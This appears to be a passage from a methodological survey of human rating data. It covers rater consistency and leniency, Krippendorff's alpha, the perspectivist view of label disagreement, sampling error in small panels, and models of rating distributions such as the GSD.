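Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. The additive model allows another explanation. A system that knew someone's lasting opinions exactly would still miss their first rating by the error in that rating. A second rating has its own error, so it would typically miss the first by about 41% more than the system does, if the two errors are independent and equally large. The system could therefore predict the first rating more accurately than the second rating does without knowing people's tastes better than they do.

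Some judgements change much less when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of AI responses for similarity on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Across 24 repeated judgements, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and never changed a score by more than one point.

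Ratings can also change because people come to understand the task differently. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored how subjective texts were and later rescored some of them. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either rater's second scores correlated with that rater's first scores. The raters may have converged on a shared idea of "subjective". But they had initially disagreed sharply on many of the rescored texts, and selecting such texts lowers any correlation with the first scores.

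*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, report how consistently raters repeat their own labels. Most researchers check only whether different raters agree.

### Leniency, and the gap between men and women

Leniency is easier to detect because it affects a person's ratings of many items. Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, found evidence of it in public data sets, and removing it usually made comparisons between items more sensitive. If everyone rates every item, personal biases shift all the means by the same amount without changing their order. The order can change if different people rate different items, because one item may get more lenient raters than another.

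Groups of raters may also differ in leniency. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MOS-Bias*, compared men's and women's ratings in BVCC, a collection of speech samples from past speech synthesis and voice conversion competitions. Eight people rated each clip. In the 4,974 clips used to train prediction models, men's ratings averaged 2.988 and women's 2.886. Men gave higher ratings whether the speaker was a man or a woman, and the gap was widest for low-quality speech.

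| MOS of the clip | Men's mean rating minus women's |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.167 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.124 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.097 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.030 |

The overall gap of 0.102 between men's and women's mean ratings is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which is about 1.2. A rater's gender is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a clip. The gap could still affect a comparison of two good systems whose means differ by a tenth of a point, if one system's panel has many more men than the other's.

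Ren and colleagues report that chance would almost never produce such a gap. Their test treats about 39,000 ratings as independent, although the same people rated many clips. The number of people matters more than the number of ratings, because each person has their own bias. If, for example, 100 men and 100 women took part and their personal biases had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.07, however many clips they rated. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 0.10 in either direction about one time in six. A test that accounts for differences between individuals would show how reliable the finding is.

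The data provide little evidence about causes. Women's ratings had a standard deviation 3% to 5% larger than men's, and the gap between men's and women's ratings narrowed for excellent speech. Together, these results are what one would expect if women used the lower grades slightly more readily. They might hear the flaws more clearly, mind them more, or take "bad" to be a milder word. The men and women may also have differed in age, hearing or equipment. Ren and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows because ratings of excellent speech run into the top of the scale, or because people agree more about good speech.

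Janowski and Pinson report an older, contrary finding by Cermak and Fay that gender, age, experience and eyesight were of no real use in predicting ratings in the 114-person video test. But a panel of that size could easily miss a gap of 0.1.

Ren and colleagues also trained a standard model to predict the average rating, without giving it the raters' gender. On new clips, its mean squared error was 0.372 against men's average ratings and 0.430 against women's. They conclude that averages lean towards men's standards and that models trained on them do too. This seems wrong, because each clip had on average 4.25 women raters and 3.6 men, which puts the overall mean slightly closer to the women's.

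A simpler possibility is that the model's predictions were too high for everyone. Suppose they were too high by $c$ on average, with men's ratings 0.05 above the overall mean and women's 0.05 below it. The difference between the two squared errors would be

$$(c+0.05)^2 - (c-0.05)^2 = 0.2c$$

Overrating clips by about 0.29 would therefore account for the whole difference of 0.058. The correlations support this explanation, because a constant overestimate does not affect a correlation, and the model's predictions correlated almost equally well with men's ratings (0.806) and women's (0.802).

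Ren and colleagues then built a model with separate outputs for men and women. Its errors fell to 0.332 for men and 0.366 for women, but its ordinary average output did almost as well, at 0.335 and 0.366. Most of the improvement came from better predictions in general rather than from adjusting them for gender.

### What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Researchers often summarise agreement in a single number. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled among the items:

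$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the expected disagreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two ratings of the same item are no more alike than two ratings picked at random.

Suppose two raters score four items, and disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. One rater gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. They differ by one point on every item, so $D_o = 1$. $D_e$ is the average squared difference across all 28 possible pairs of the eight ratings. The squared differences add up to 96, so $D_e = 96/28 = 3.43$. Alpha is $1 - 1/3.43 = 0.71$.

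The second rater in this example is simply more lenient. Very different patterns can produce nearly the same result:

| Pattern | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater always one point higher | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 0.71 |
| One-point differences in both directions | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 4 | 0.71 |
| Agreement on all items but one | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 0.70 |

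The first two rows have the same alpha because the calculation doesn't use who gave which rating, so alpha can't distinguish consistent leniency from errors in both directions. In the third row, all the disagreement comes from one item, which may be faulty or may divide opinion. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also lists ambiguous tasks, several valid readings and inconsistent raters as possible reasons for low agreement.

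Alpha also depends on how varied the items are. If the first pair of raters had scored only items 2 and 3, they would still differ by one point on each, but the expected disagreement would fall to 1.33 and alpha to 0.25. A low alpha can therefore result from similar items, even when the raters are just as careful.

The ordinal version of alpha calculates the distance between two points on the scale from the number of ratings that fall between them, so it does not assume equal steps. Alpha values from studies that use different versions are not directly comparable.

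### Faulty items in the ORCA data

Raters can sometimes say what is wrong with an item. When Sedláček and colleagues collected ratings of AI answers about sound recordings for ORCA, they let raters flag an incomplete question, a wrong reference answer, an inadequate explanation or an ambiguous case. Raters could also report that they lacked the expertise to judge.

The researchers spent two weeks reviewing the flagged cases in their first two sets of questions. They made 402 corrections to questions, 316 to explanations and 73 to reference answers. They also discarded all 3,150 ratings (32% of the total) for 545 of the 1,872 questions that raters had worked on. Agreement between raters, measured by ordinal alpha, was 0.59 for the discarded ratings and 0.82 for the rest, compared with 0.76 for all ratings.

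In a third set, dropping flagged questions without correcting them raised alpha from 0.76 to 0.83. These figures suggest that much of the original disagreement came from the questions. Raters have to guess what an incomplete question means, and when a reference answer is wrong, they have to choose between it and their own judgement. Adding more raters would not fix either problem.

Some of the discarded disagreement may have been genuine. Sedláček and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to unreliable items rather than genuine disagreement, but a question that one person flags as ambiguous may have two sensible readings. Removing it raises alpha and may also remove the kind of disagreement they want their model to predict. Even on the discarded items, an alpha of 0.59 means that raters agreed far more than they would by chance.

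Without such flags, researchers have to look for problem items in the ratings themselves. *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency* (2020) offers a method for finding items that seem especially hard to score, and tests it on experiments with 9 to 33 ratings per item. Experimenters would still need to examine each item to learn why it is difficult.

### Asking raters to judge their explanations

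In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from valid differences by asking raters for their reasons. The task was natural language inference, in which a rater reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral").

In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four raters labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. They could choose more than one label for a pair. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who chose it still thought their own explanation made sense.

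Four raters compared two statements about the price of preprints. The first was that a newspaper's price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater chose "entailment", apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and all four later rejected that explanation. Two chose "neutral" because the text gave only a minimum price, and all four accepted their reasoning. The fourth chose "contradiction" and later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other raters thought it made sense. The method counts "contradiction" as an error because it considers only the verdict of the rater who gave the explanation.

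The raters had assigned 878 labels, counting each label once per pair of statements, and 749 remained, so about 15% were errors by this definition. Agreement, measured by a version of alpha designed for sets of labels, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted would raise it to 0.69, but part of that rise is automatic because this rule removes unpopular labels.

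After the raters reviewed the labels, an average of 1.5 per pair remained, so much of the disagreement was not due to mistakes that they recognised. The average would probably be lower for ordinary material, because these pairs came from a collection on which earlier raters had already disagreed. The review can also go wrong, since a rater may defend a mistake or abandon a reasonable interpretation after reading someone else's explanation.

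Chew and colleagues used these data to estimate how much each source contributes, and their estimates depended heavily on how they defined error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the variance between items was 0.55 and the variance between raters was only 0.09. When they instead counted labels that raters later rejected themselves, the variance between raters was 1.41 and the variance between items was close to zero. Raters were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that they had a definite reading in mind even when others disagreed.

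In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues examined who accepted whose explanations. The largest source of variation was the judge (1.16), because some people were stricter than others. The item came second (0.94). A smaller part (0.23) came from particular pairs who accepted each other's reasoning unusually often or rarely. Chew and colleagues take this last part as a sign of lasting differences in interpretation, and conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one.

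That conclusion rests on four raters. In four of the 16 combinations of author and judge, people judged their own work, which they may have favoured. The judges differed in leniency, but they may still have read the statements the same way. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training, and that experts and novices may disagree because the experts know more.

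## The perspectivist view of labelling

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit their data better than a shared one, which supports a wider view called perspectivism. Perspectivists hold that researchers should keep and use raters' differing labels instead of merging them into one answer. This view goes further than accepting that some disagreement is real, because someone could accept that people honestly differ over a joke or a speech clip and still think the average is the best thing to report.

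*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes perspectivism as a growing movement in language-processing research. Its supporters want data sets to include every rater's label and want to evaluate AI models against those labels. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) notes that related work goes by other names, including "pluralistic" and "descriptive".

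### How the view developed

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption that every example has one correct interpretation. Their raters read medical sentences and chose how two highlighted terms were related. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. For antibiotics and typhus in that sentence, some raters chose "treats" and others chose "prevents".

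Aroyo and Welty took disagreement between raters as a sign that a sentence was vague. They replaced single labels with a count of the raters who chose each relation, and found that the proportions became stable with about 15 raters per sentence. They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their method does not depend on this sweeping claim, because a sentence's vagueness is a fact about the sentence, and the counts describe it better than a single label does.

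*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021; later version by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) named the approach "data perspectivism" and divided it into two forms. Weak perspectivism means collecting labels from many raters and then reducing them to one, for example by majority vote. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels through training and testing. By these definitions, an ordinary MOS test is already weakly perspectivist, because many people's ratings are reduced to one number, so reporting the mean alone conflicts only with the strong form.

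The line between weak and strong perspectivism is unclear. One technique copies each item into the training data once for every label it received. The paper's text presents this as the simplest strong method, but one of its tables lists it as weak. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) adds a "radical" form, in which researchers train a separate model for each rater.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to mistakes. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

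Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe how researchers first treated variation in labels as noise and later as a signal that could improve models. They argue that researchers should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). Researchers who keep unmerged labels only to improve models should drop them when they don't help, but a small loss of accuracy is no reason to drop them if representing people's differing values is itself a goal.

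In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) also make a moral case. After reviewing 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, they argue that standard methods treat raters as noisy sensors and mistake pluralism for error. Their analysis is qualitative, and their search terms included "epistemic justice", so it does not show how common the problem is.

### Three test cases

Perspectivists argue that some items have no single right label, so disagreement between raters on these items carries information. Merging the labels discards that information and favours the larger group. Perspectivists therefore recommend that researchers publish the unmerged labels and use them in training and evaluation.

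Counting objects is a hard case for this argument. Suppose a photograph shows seven birds, and five raters enter 7, 7, 7, 6 and 70. A majority vote gives the right answer, but the mean is 19.4. The 6 may be a useful sign that two birds overlap, but it is not a point of view that needs to be represented. Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for some questions, such as "Does this image contain a bird?" However, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which raters differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. If one of the seven birds is painted on a sign, the rater who entered 6 may have correctly counted only the real birds.

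The argument works much better for a real post in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, a joke that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day, the one day of the year when fake news is acceptable. Six raters scored its offensiveness 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, where 0 means "no", 1 "maybe" and 2 "yes". The mean is 1, which nobody chose, and a majority vote ends in a tie. The paper suggests that some raters saw contempt for a politician and others saw legitimate political humour. The ratings alone can't confirm that explanation. If it is right, neither side is mistaken, and the split describes the reaction to the post better than any single label could.

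The amount of distortion in a speech clip is a matter of fact, but how bad it sounds depends partly on the listener's hearing and taste. Suppose five listeners rate a clip 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Some of the spread will also come from random error and from some listeners being more lenient than others. An engineer comparing two versions of a phone system can reasonably treat the spread as noise around a true quality. A provider who wants to know how many customers will complain needs to know how many listeners gave the clip a 2.

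Whether merging ratings favours the larger group depends on the method. Fleisig and colleagues use "averaging" for both majority votes and means, but the two treat minorities differently. Suppose 40% of people find each of 100 comments offensive. With large panels, a majority vote labels all 100 comments inoffensive, and a model trained on those labels learns that none of them offends anyone. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "inoffensive" as 0, the mean is 0.4 for every comment. The mean counts the minority in proportion to its size, and for a yes-or-no question it gives the whole distribution. The objection that merging silences minorities therefore applies mainly to majority votes, though means of graded ratings also lose information.

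The recommendation to publish individual labels is the easiest to defend, because even someone who regards all disagreement as error can use them to find careless raters, correct for leniency and calculate standard errors. HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings of AI answers, originally contained only the mean of five raters' scores, but Xu and colleagues note that an update added the individual ratings.

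Training and evaluating models on unmerged labels requires more justification, because the models also learn from the raters' errors. In 2022, Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation still tested their models against merged labels. Such tests can't show whether a model represents the variation well.

### Vague instructions

Raters may disagree only because their instructions were unclear. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by distinguishing two ways to set up a labelling task in natural language processing (NLP). Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own beliefs, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief, which the researchers set out in guidelines. In a prescriptive task, disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that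 the guidelines need revising.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
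| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Based on the first group's figures, its raters would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, so 73.9% agreement is a small improvement on chance. The detailed guidelines made a real difference, but a more official-sounding question and a short definition did not.

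The raters with detailed guidelines judged whether a post broke a rule, not whether they found it hateful. The people who wrote the rule had already made the contentious decisions, so these raters' judgements don't show that raters disagree only because the task is unclear.

Aroyo and Welty complain that detailed guidelines raise agreement without improving quality. Under one set they criticise, raters had to assume that geographical relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counted as saying that she was located there.

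A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know how many people the April Fools' post offends needs descriptive ones. The objection does hold for data sets whose makers never chose between the two, which Röttger and colleagues say was the usual practice. In such data, nobody can tell whether raters disagreed because they held different beliefs or because they guessed differently about what the task was.

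Many tasks need some of each. As Fleisig and colleagues point out, a rater could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Unreasonable judgements of offensiveness are much harder to identify. The purpose of the task also affects the answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Balagopalan and colleagues, whose raters were more willing to say that an outfit had certain features than that it broke a dress code banning them.

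### Errors recorded as opinions

Keeping every label also preserves raters' mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. One of the 2s for the April Fools' post could be a mistake of this kind.

Another post in the same data criticises men who call their girlfriends insulting names, and its ratings were 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. The researchers suggest that the raters who chose 2 were reacting to the insults the post quotes. Those raters may believe that quoting the words is offensive in itself, or they may have read too quickly to notice the post's point.

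Basile and colleagues listed separating error from subjectivity as an open problem in 2021, and Xu and colleagues still described it as a challenge in 2025. The 2025 paper also cites evidence that error is not the main cause of disagreement. In two collections of people's preferences between AI answers, raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

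Researchers can check raters without requiring them to agree. Fleisig and colleagues recommend testing whether people repeat their own answers and including control items that leave no room for reasonable disagreement. Aroyo and Welty instead set aside the least clear sentences, then flag anyone who consistently disagrees with the panel as a whole and rarely agrees with any individual on it. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective.

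This protects a minority only if several of its members are on the panel. If only one rater belongs to the community that a slur targets, their labels may look just like those of someone who isn't paying attention. But the rater from that community may understand the slur better than everyone else, in which case the panel's average is biased.

### Who does the rating

Unmerged labels preserve only the opinions of the people on the panel. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, are disproportionately young and white. Many projects also set no limit on how many items one person may label, so a few busy raters can dominate the data. According to Munir and colleagues, workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the client wants rather than their own opinions, to avoid losing pay.

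Recruiting a representative panel for every item is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per item. They cite one study that used 641 raters, but for only 15 examples.

The mean has the same weakness, but researchers can correct it more easily if they keep individual labels and record who the raters are. Suppose 80% of a panel is under 35, compared with 40% of a website's users. If 60% of the younger raters and 20% of the older ones find a post offensive, that is 52% of the whole panel. Weighting the two age groups by their share of the users gives 36%, which is no longer a majority. Xu and colleagues recommend this technique, which survey researchers call poststratification. It works only if the older raters are typical of the older users.

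A broad panel of raters is not always appropriate. Fleisig and colleagues think that everyone in a community should have a say in its norms, but that people without medical training should not label data that requires it. Expertise can also lead to labelling errors. In Aroyo and Welty's study, one sentence said only that a doctor had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The medical experts marked haemophilia as the cause of the joint disease because they knew it was, while the untrained raters followed the task and labelled only what the sentence said.

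### One decision from many opinions

A moderator must either hide the April Fools' post or leave it up, but can do so without reducing the raters' judgements to a single label. A website could, for example, hide any post that at least 40% of its users would find offensive. It would not have to decide whether the post really is offensive, but someone would have to weigh offence against free expression to choose the threshold. A majority vote sets that threshold at 50%, often without anyone discussing it.

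Xu and colleagues draw a comparison with courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions. The published dissents help people challenge or revisit the decision later, though they do little for the losing side in the meantime.

Sometimes one answer can satisfy people who seem to disagree. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one rater prefers an AI answer because it isn't discriminatory, and another prefers a different answer because it is concise. A concise answer that isn't discriminatory would suit both. Giving each user a different answer would also avoid some conflicts, but it could mean giving people misinformation they already believe.

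The objection is stronger when researchers evaluate a model that gives only one answer. Fleisig and colleagues admit that the field can measure the quality of such an answer only by its similarity to the merged label. Some researchers have proposed testing models only on items that raters agree about. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, reply that this might raise the scores but would hide what the task is really like. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) also keeps the items that raters disagree about, and evaluates models on the two kinds separately to show whether a model does well only on the easy ones.

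### Distributions, individuals and groups

Perspectivists also disagree with each other about what to keep. A rating distribution is itself an aggregate, so it can show that half the raters find a post offensive, but not who they are or whether the same people object to other posts.

Suppose raters A to F split evenly over one post and then split evenly over a second. There are several ways this could happen, including these two:

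| Raters | First post | Second post, if the same people object | Second post, if the others object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D, E and F | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If half the raters object to each of two posts, each post's rating distribution is the same whether the same people object both times or the other half objects to the second post. But a website that shows both posts offends half the raters in the first case and all of them in the second.

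Leonardelli and colleagues included both approaches in their 2025 competition. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for an item, and the other was to predict each rater's label. In one example, four raters judged how sarcastic it was to answer "hi!" with "hi", and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The distribution is 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3. It doesn't show which rater gave which label, but it can be calculated from the individual labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, where they predicted each rater's label and then pooled the predictions into a distribution.

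Individual labels can also reveal rating habits that look like opinions. In the competition, raters scored how close in meaning two questions were. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that one of the four raters used 0, the middle of the scale, far more than the others did, even for unrelated questions. In a distribution, this would look like disagreement about the questions, but the rater may only have been using the scale differently.

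Neither kind of data shows why people chose their labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) criticises distributions for this, and *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) tries to address it by modelling each rater's explanations as well as their labels.

Keeping raters separate has its own drawbacks. A model needs many labels from one person to learn how that person judges, and a detailed record of someone's views on politics or hate speech puts their privacy at risk. The raters are also rarely the people who will use the system. If a provider only wants to know what share of users will be unhappy, the distribution of ratings is enough.

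Grouping raters by age, gender or ethnicity looks like a good compromise, because a group supplies more labels than any one person. It can also reveal real patterns. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite research in which raters who were not Black were more likely to call African American English toxic.

Demographics often predict ratings poorly. In the studies that Fleisig and colleagues review, race helped predict people's judgements of hate speech, but gender and education did not. It helped a great deal to know how people used social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem. Gender was also a weak predictor of the speech ratings in *MOS-Bias*. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) notes that when information about raters improves a model, the model has often learned the habits of particular people rather than a pattern their group shares.

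Even a real difference between groups may be little help in predicting what an individual thinks. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another find a post offensive. A model that gives everyone their group's majority answer will be wrong about 40% of the people in each group. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring a person's opinion from a figure for their group, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. They add that models meant to amplify minority views may produce stereotypes instead, especially when the categories are coarse or the group has few raters. There is still a case for recruiting raters from many groups, because people affected by a system should have a say in it even if they turn out to agree with everyone else.

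Xu and Jurgens report that the most successful models use partial pooling, which combines data from one rater with data from others. Predictions rely mostly on the pattern shared across raters when someone has labelled five items, and mostly on that person's own labels when they have labelled five hundred. If the shared pattern comes from a demographic group, though, the predictions will still make raters with few labels look more like the rest of their group than they really are.

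## What a small panel of raters can establish

A panel of five is a small sample of everyone who might have rated the item, and another five people would usually produce a different histogram. Even when every rating is kept, the histogram is therefore only a rough estimate of the rating distribution, usually much rougher than the mean opinion score (MOS) is as an estimate of the population mean.

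### Sampling error in a histogram

Suppose $R$ raters come at random from a population in which a share $f_k$ would choose point $k$. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*, use the standard formula for the probability that $n_1$ raters choose 1, $n_2$ choose 2 and so on:

$$P(n_1, \dots, n_5) = \frac{R!}{n_1! \cdots n_5!}\, f_1^{n_1} \cdots f_5^{n_5}$$

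Five raters on a five-point scale can produce only 126 different histograms, because each person moves a share by 20 percentage points. For a mean of 3, the binomial model gives shares of about 6%, 25%, 38%, 25% and 6%. If five raters are drawn from that distribution, three histograms tie as the most likely result, each with a probability of only 6.6%. About half of all five-person panels would contain no 1s or 5s, although one person in eight in the population would choose one of those ratings.

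The standard error of a single share $f$ estimated from $R$ raters is $\sqrt{f(1-f)/R}$. If half the population would rate a clip good or better, the estimate from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Five raters can't split evenly, so the estimate will be 40% or 60% in five cases out of eight, and further from 50% in the rest.

| Raters | Standard error of a 50% share | Chance that an evenly split item looks unanimous | Chance of missing a 10% minority entirely |
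|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 22 points | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.2% | 35% |
| 24 | 10 points | Almost zero | 8% |
| 100 | 5 points | Almost zero | Almost zero |

An item is evenly split if half the population would give it one rating and half would give it another. Among 1,000 such items with five raters each, about 62 would appear to have complete agreement. Most of the AI answers in ORCA have only two or three ratings. An evenly split item looks unanimous half the time with two raters and a quarter of the time with three.

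Unanimity in a small panel is also weak evidence of agreement in the population. If only 55% of people would give a clip a 4, five randomly chosen raters would all give it a 4 about one time in twenty.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters. A provider who wants to estimate the share of satisfied users to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, may need about 385 raters per item.

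### Confidence intervals for small panels

The mean needs fewer raters, but its usual confidence interval also has problems when the panel is small. Suppose five people rate a clip 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The MOS is 4.8, and the usual 95% interval runs from 4.24 to 5.36, past the top of the scale. Hoßfeld and colleagues point out that cutting the interval off at 5 is not a correct fix. If all five people choose 5, the interval shrinks to a single point, even though five ratings still leave the true mean uncertain.

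They propose an interval based on the binomial model, which treats each rating as four coin tosses. The five ratings above become 20 tosses with 19 heads. A standard method for proportions then gives an interval for the chance of heads. Converted back to the rating scale, this interval runs from about 4.0 to just under 5. Five ratings of 5 give a range from 4.33 to 5.

In simulations, Hoßfeld and colleagues found that the binomial method worked well and that its intervals never extended beyond the rating scale. Resampling the panel's own ratings gave narrower intervals, but they contained the true mean less often. The binomial intervals tend to be wider than necessary because most real ratings vary less than the model implies. Clip C's ratings vary four times as much as the model implies, so the binomial interval for a clip like that would be too narrow.

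### Describing a distribution with two numbers

A distribution over a five-point scale has four free numbers, since the five shares must add up to one. Estimates of all four from only ten ratings can be far off by chance. The binomial model needs only the mean, but it gives the same spread to every item with the same mean. Several researchers have settled on models that use the mean and the variance to derive the rest of the distribution.

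Janowski, Ćmiel and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Score Distribution*, designed one such rule, known as the GSD. Its second number, $\rho$, locates the variance $v$ between the largest and smallest values that the mean allows:

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - v}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means raters agree as closely as the mean allows, and a $\rho$ of 0 means every rater chooses either 1 or 5. When the variance equals the binomial model's, the GSD is the binomial distribution. When the variance is lower, the GSD is a mixture of the binomial and the tightest possible distribution, in which everyone chooses the point or two points nearest the mean. When the variance is higher, the coins' bias varies from rater to rater, which pushes ratings towards the ends of the scale.

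In the hidden-scale models that Liddell and Kruschke recommend, the mean and spread of the hidden curve determine the share of ratings in each of the five categories, provided the thresholds are fixed.

Saupe, Rusek and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum entropy and quantized metric models for absolute category ratings*, added a maximum entropy model. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over its options. The model picks the most even distribution that has the required mean and variance, so that it adds as little as possible to what those two numbers say. The shares always have the form

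$$f_k \propto e^{\alpha k + \beta k^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take whatever values produce the right mean and variance.

These rules can disagree noticeably. For an item with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.64, which is the average rating variance in Pieper and Voran's tests, they give these shares:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSD | 4% | 16% | 60% | 16% | 4% |
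| Hidden bell curve, even thresholds | 2% | 23% | 50% | 23% | 2% |
| Maximum entropy | 2% | 23% | 50% | 23% | 2% |

The GSD estimates that 20% of raters would answer "good" or better, while the other models estimate 25%, so the choice of model affects the figure that a provider cares about most.

### How well the models fit

Nawała, Janowski and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Score Distribution*, tested the GSD on about 1.18 million ratings from 33 experiments. The GSD fitted the ratings from standard laboratory tests of speech and video, while a model that uses a hidden bell curve with fixed thresholds did not. Neither model fitted once the researchers added less conventional quality tests, and neither fitted two collections of film ratings.

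The film result may mean that two numbers can't describe matters of taste, or it may reflect the sample size. The larger of the film collections has about 270 ratings per film, compared with 24 per item in many laboratory tests, and smaller faults in a model can be detected with a larger sample.

Nawała and colleagues also tested whether the GSD could describe the ratings of people outside the sample. They took 234 items with at least 144 ratings each, drew 12, 24 or 50 ratings per item, and compared the probability of the full set under the GSD fitted to the drawn ratings with its probability under their histogram. The GSD did better at all three sizes, most clearly at 12. But for 110 of these items, the full set came from 27 people who repeated the test up to ten times. Those ratings mix differences between people with each person's inconsistency, so they are a poor substitute for ratings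 from 228 separate people.

Saupe and colleagues compared six models on two collections. KonIQ-10k has 10,073 images with about 107 ratings each from people recruited online. VQEG HDTV has 864 videos with 24 ratings each from a laboratory study. The researchers fitted each model to every item's rating histogram and tested whether the remaining mismatch was larger than chance would explain. A correct model should fail this test for about 5% of items.

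| Model | KonIQ-10k images that fail | VQEG HDTV videos that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden scale, logit-logistic curve | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Hidden scale, logistic curve | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Hidden scale, bell curve | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Hidden scale, beta curve | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| GSD | 27.7% | 2.1% |

The logit-logistic curve is a flexible curve on a hidden scale with a fixed top and bottom. It was the only model to meet the researchers' criterion on the KonIQ-10k images, although several others came close. The GSD did far worse there, perhaps because it concentrates ratings next to the mean, as in the example above.

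All six models passed the test on the videos, but this is weaker evidence in their favour because, with 24 ratings per video, the test can detect only large faults. Saupe and colleagues also calculated the test's results with an approximation that Nawała and colleagues had avoided because it is meant for large samples.

A separate analysis by Saupe and colleagues supports the idea that two numbers are nearly enough. They used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the differences between histograms. Two patterns explained 95.5% of the variation in KonIQ-10k and 83.3% in VQEG HDTV. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because a histogram of 24 ratings has more random variation than one of 107, and that variation follows no common pattern. The two patterns are also not exactly the mean and variance. And the 95.5% figure describes the whole collection,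 so a few contested images could differ sharply from the rest without lowering it much.

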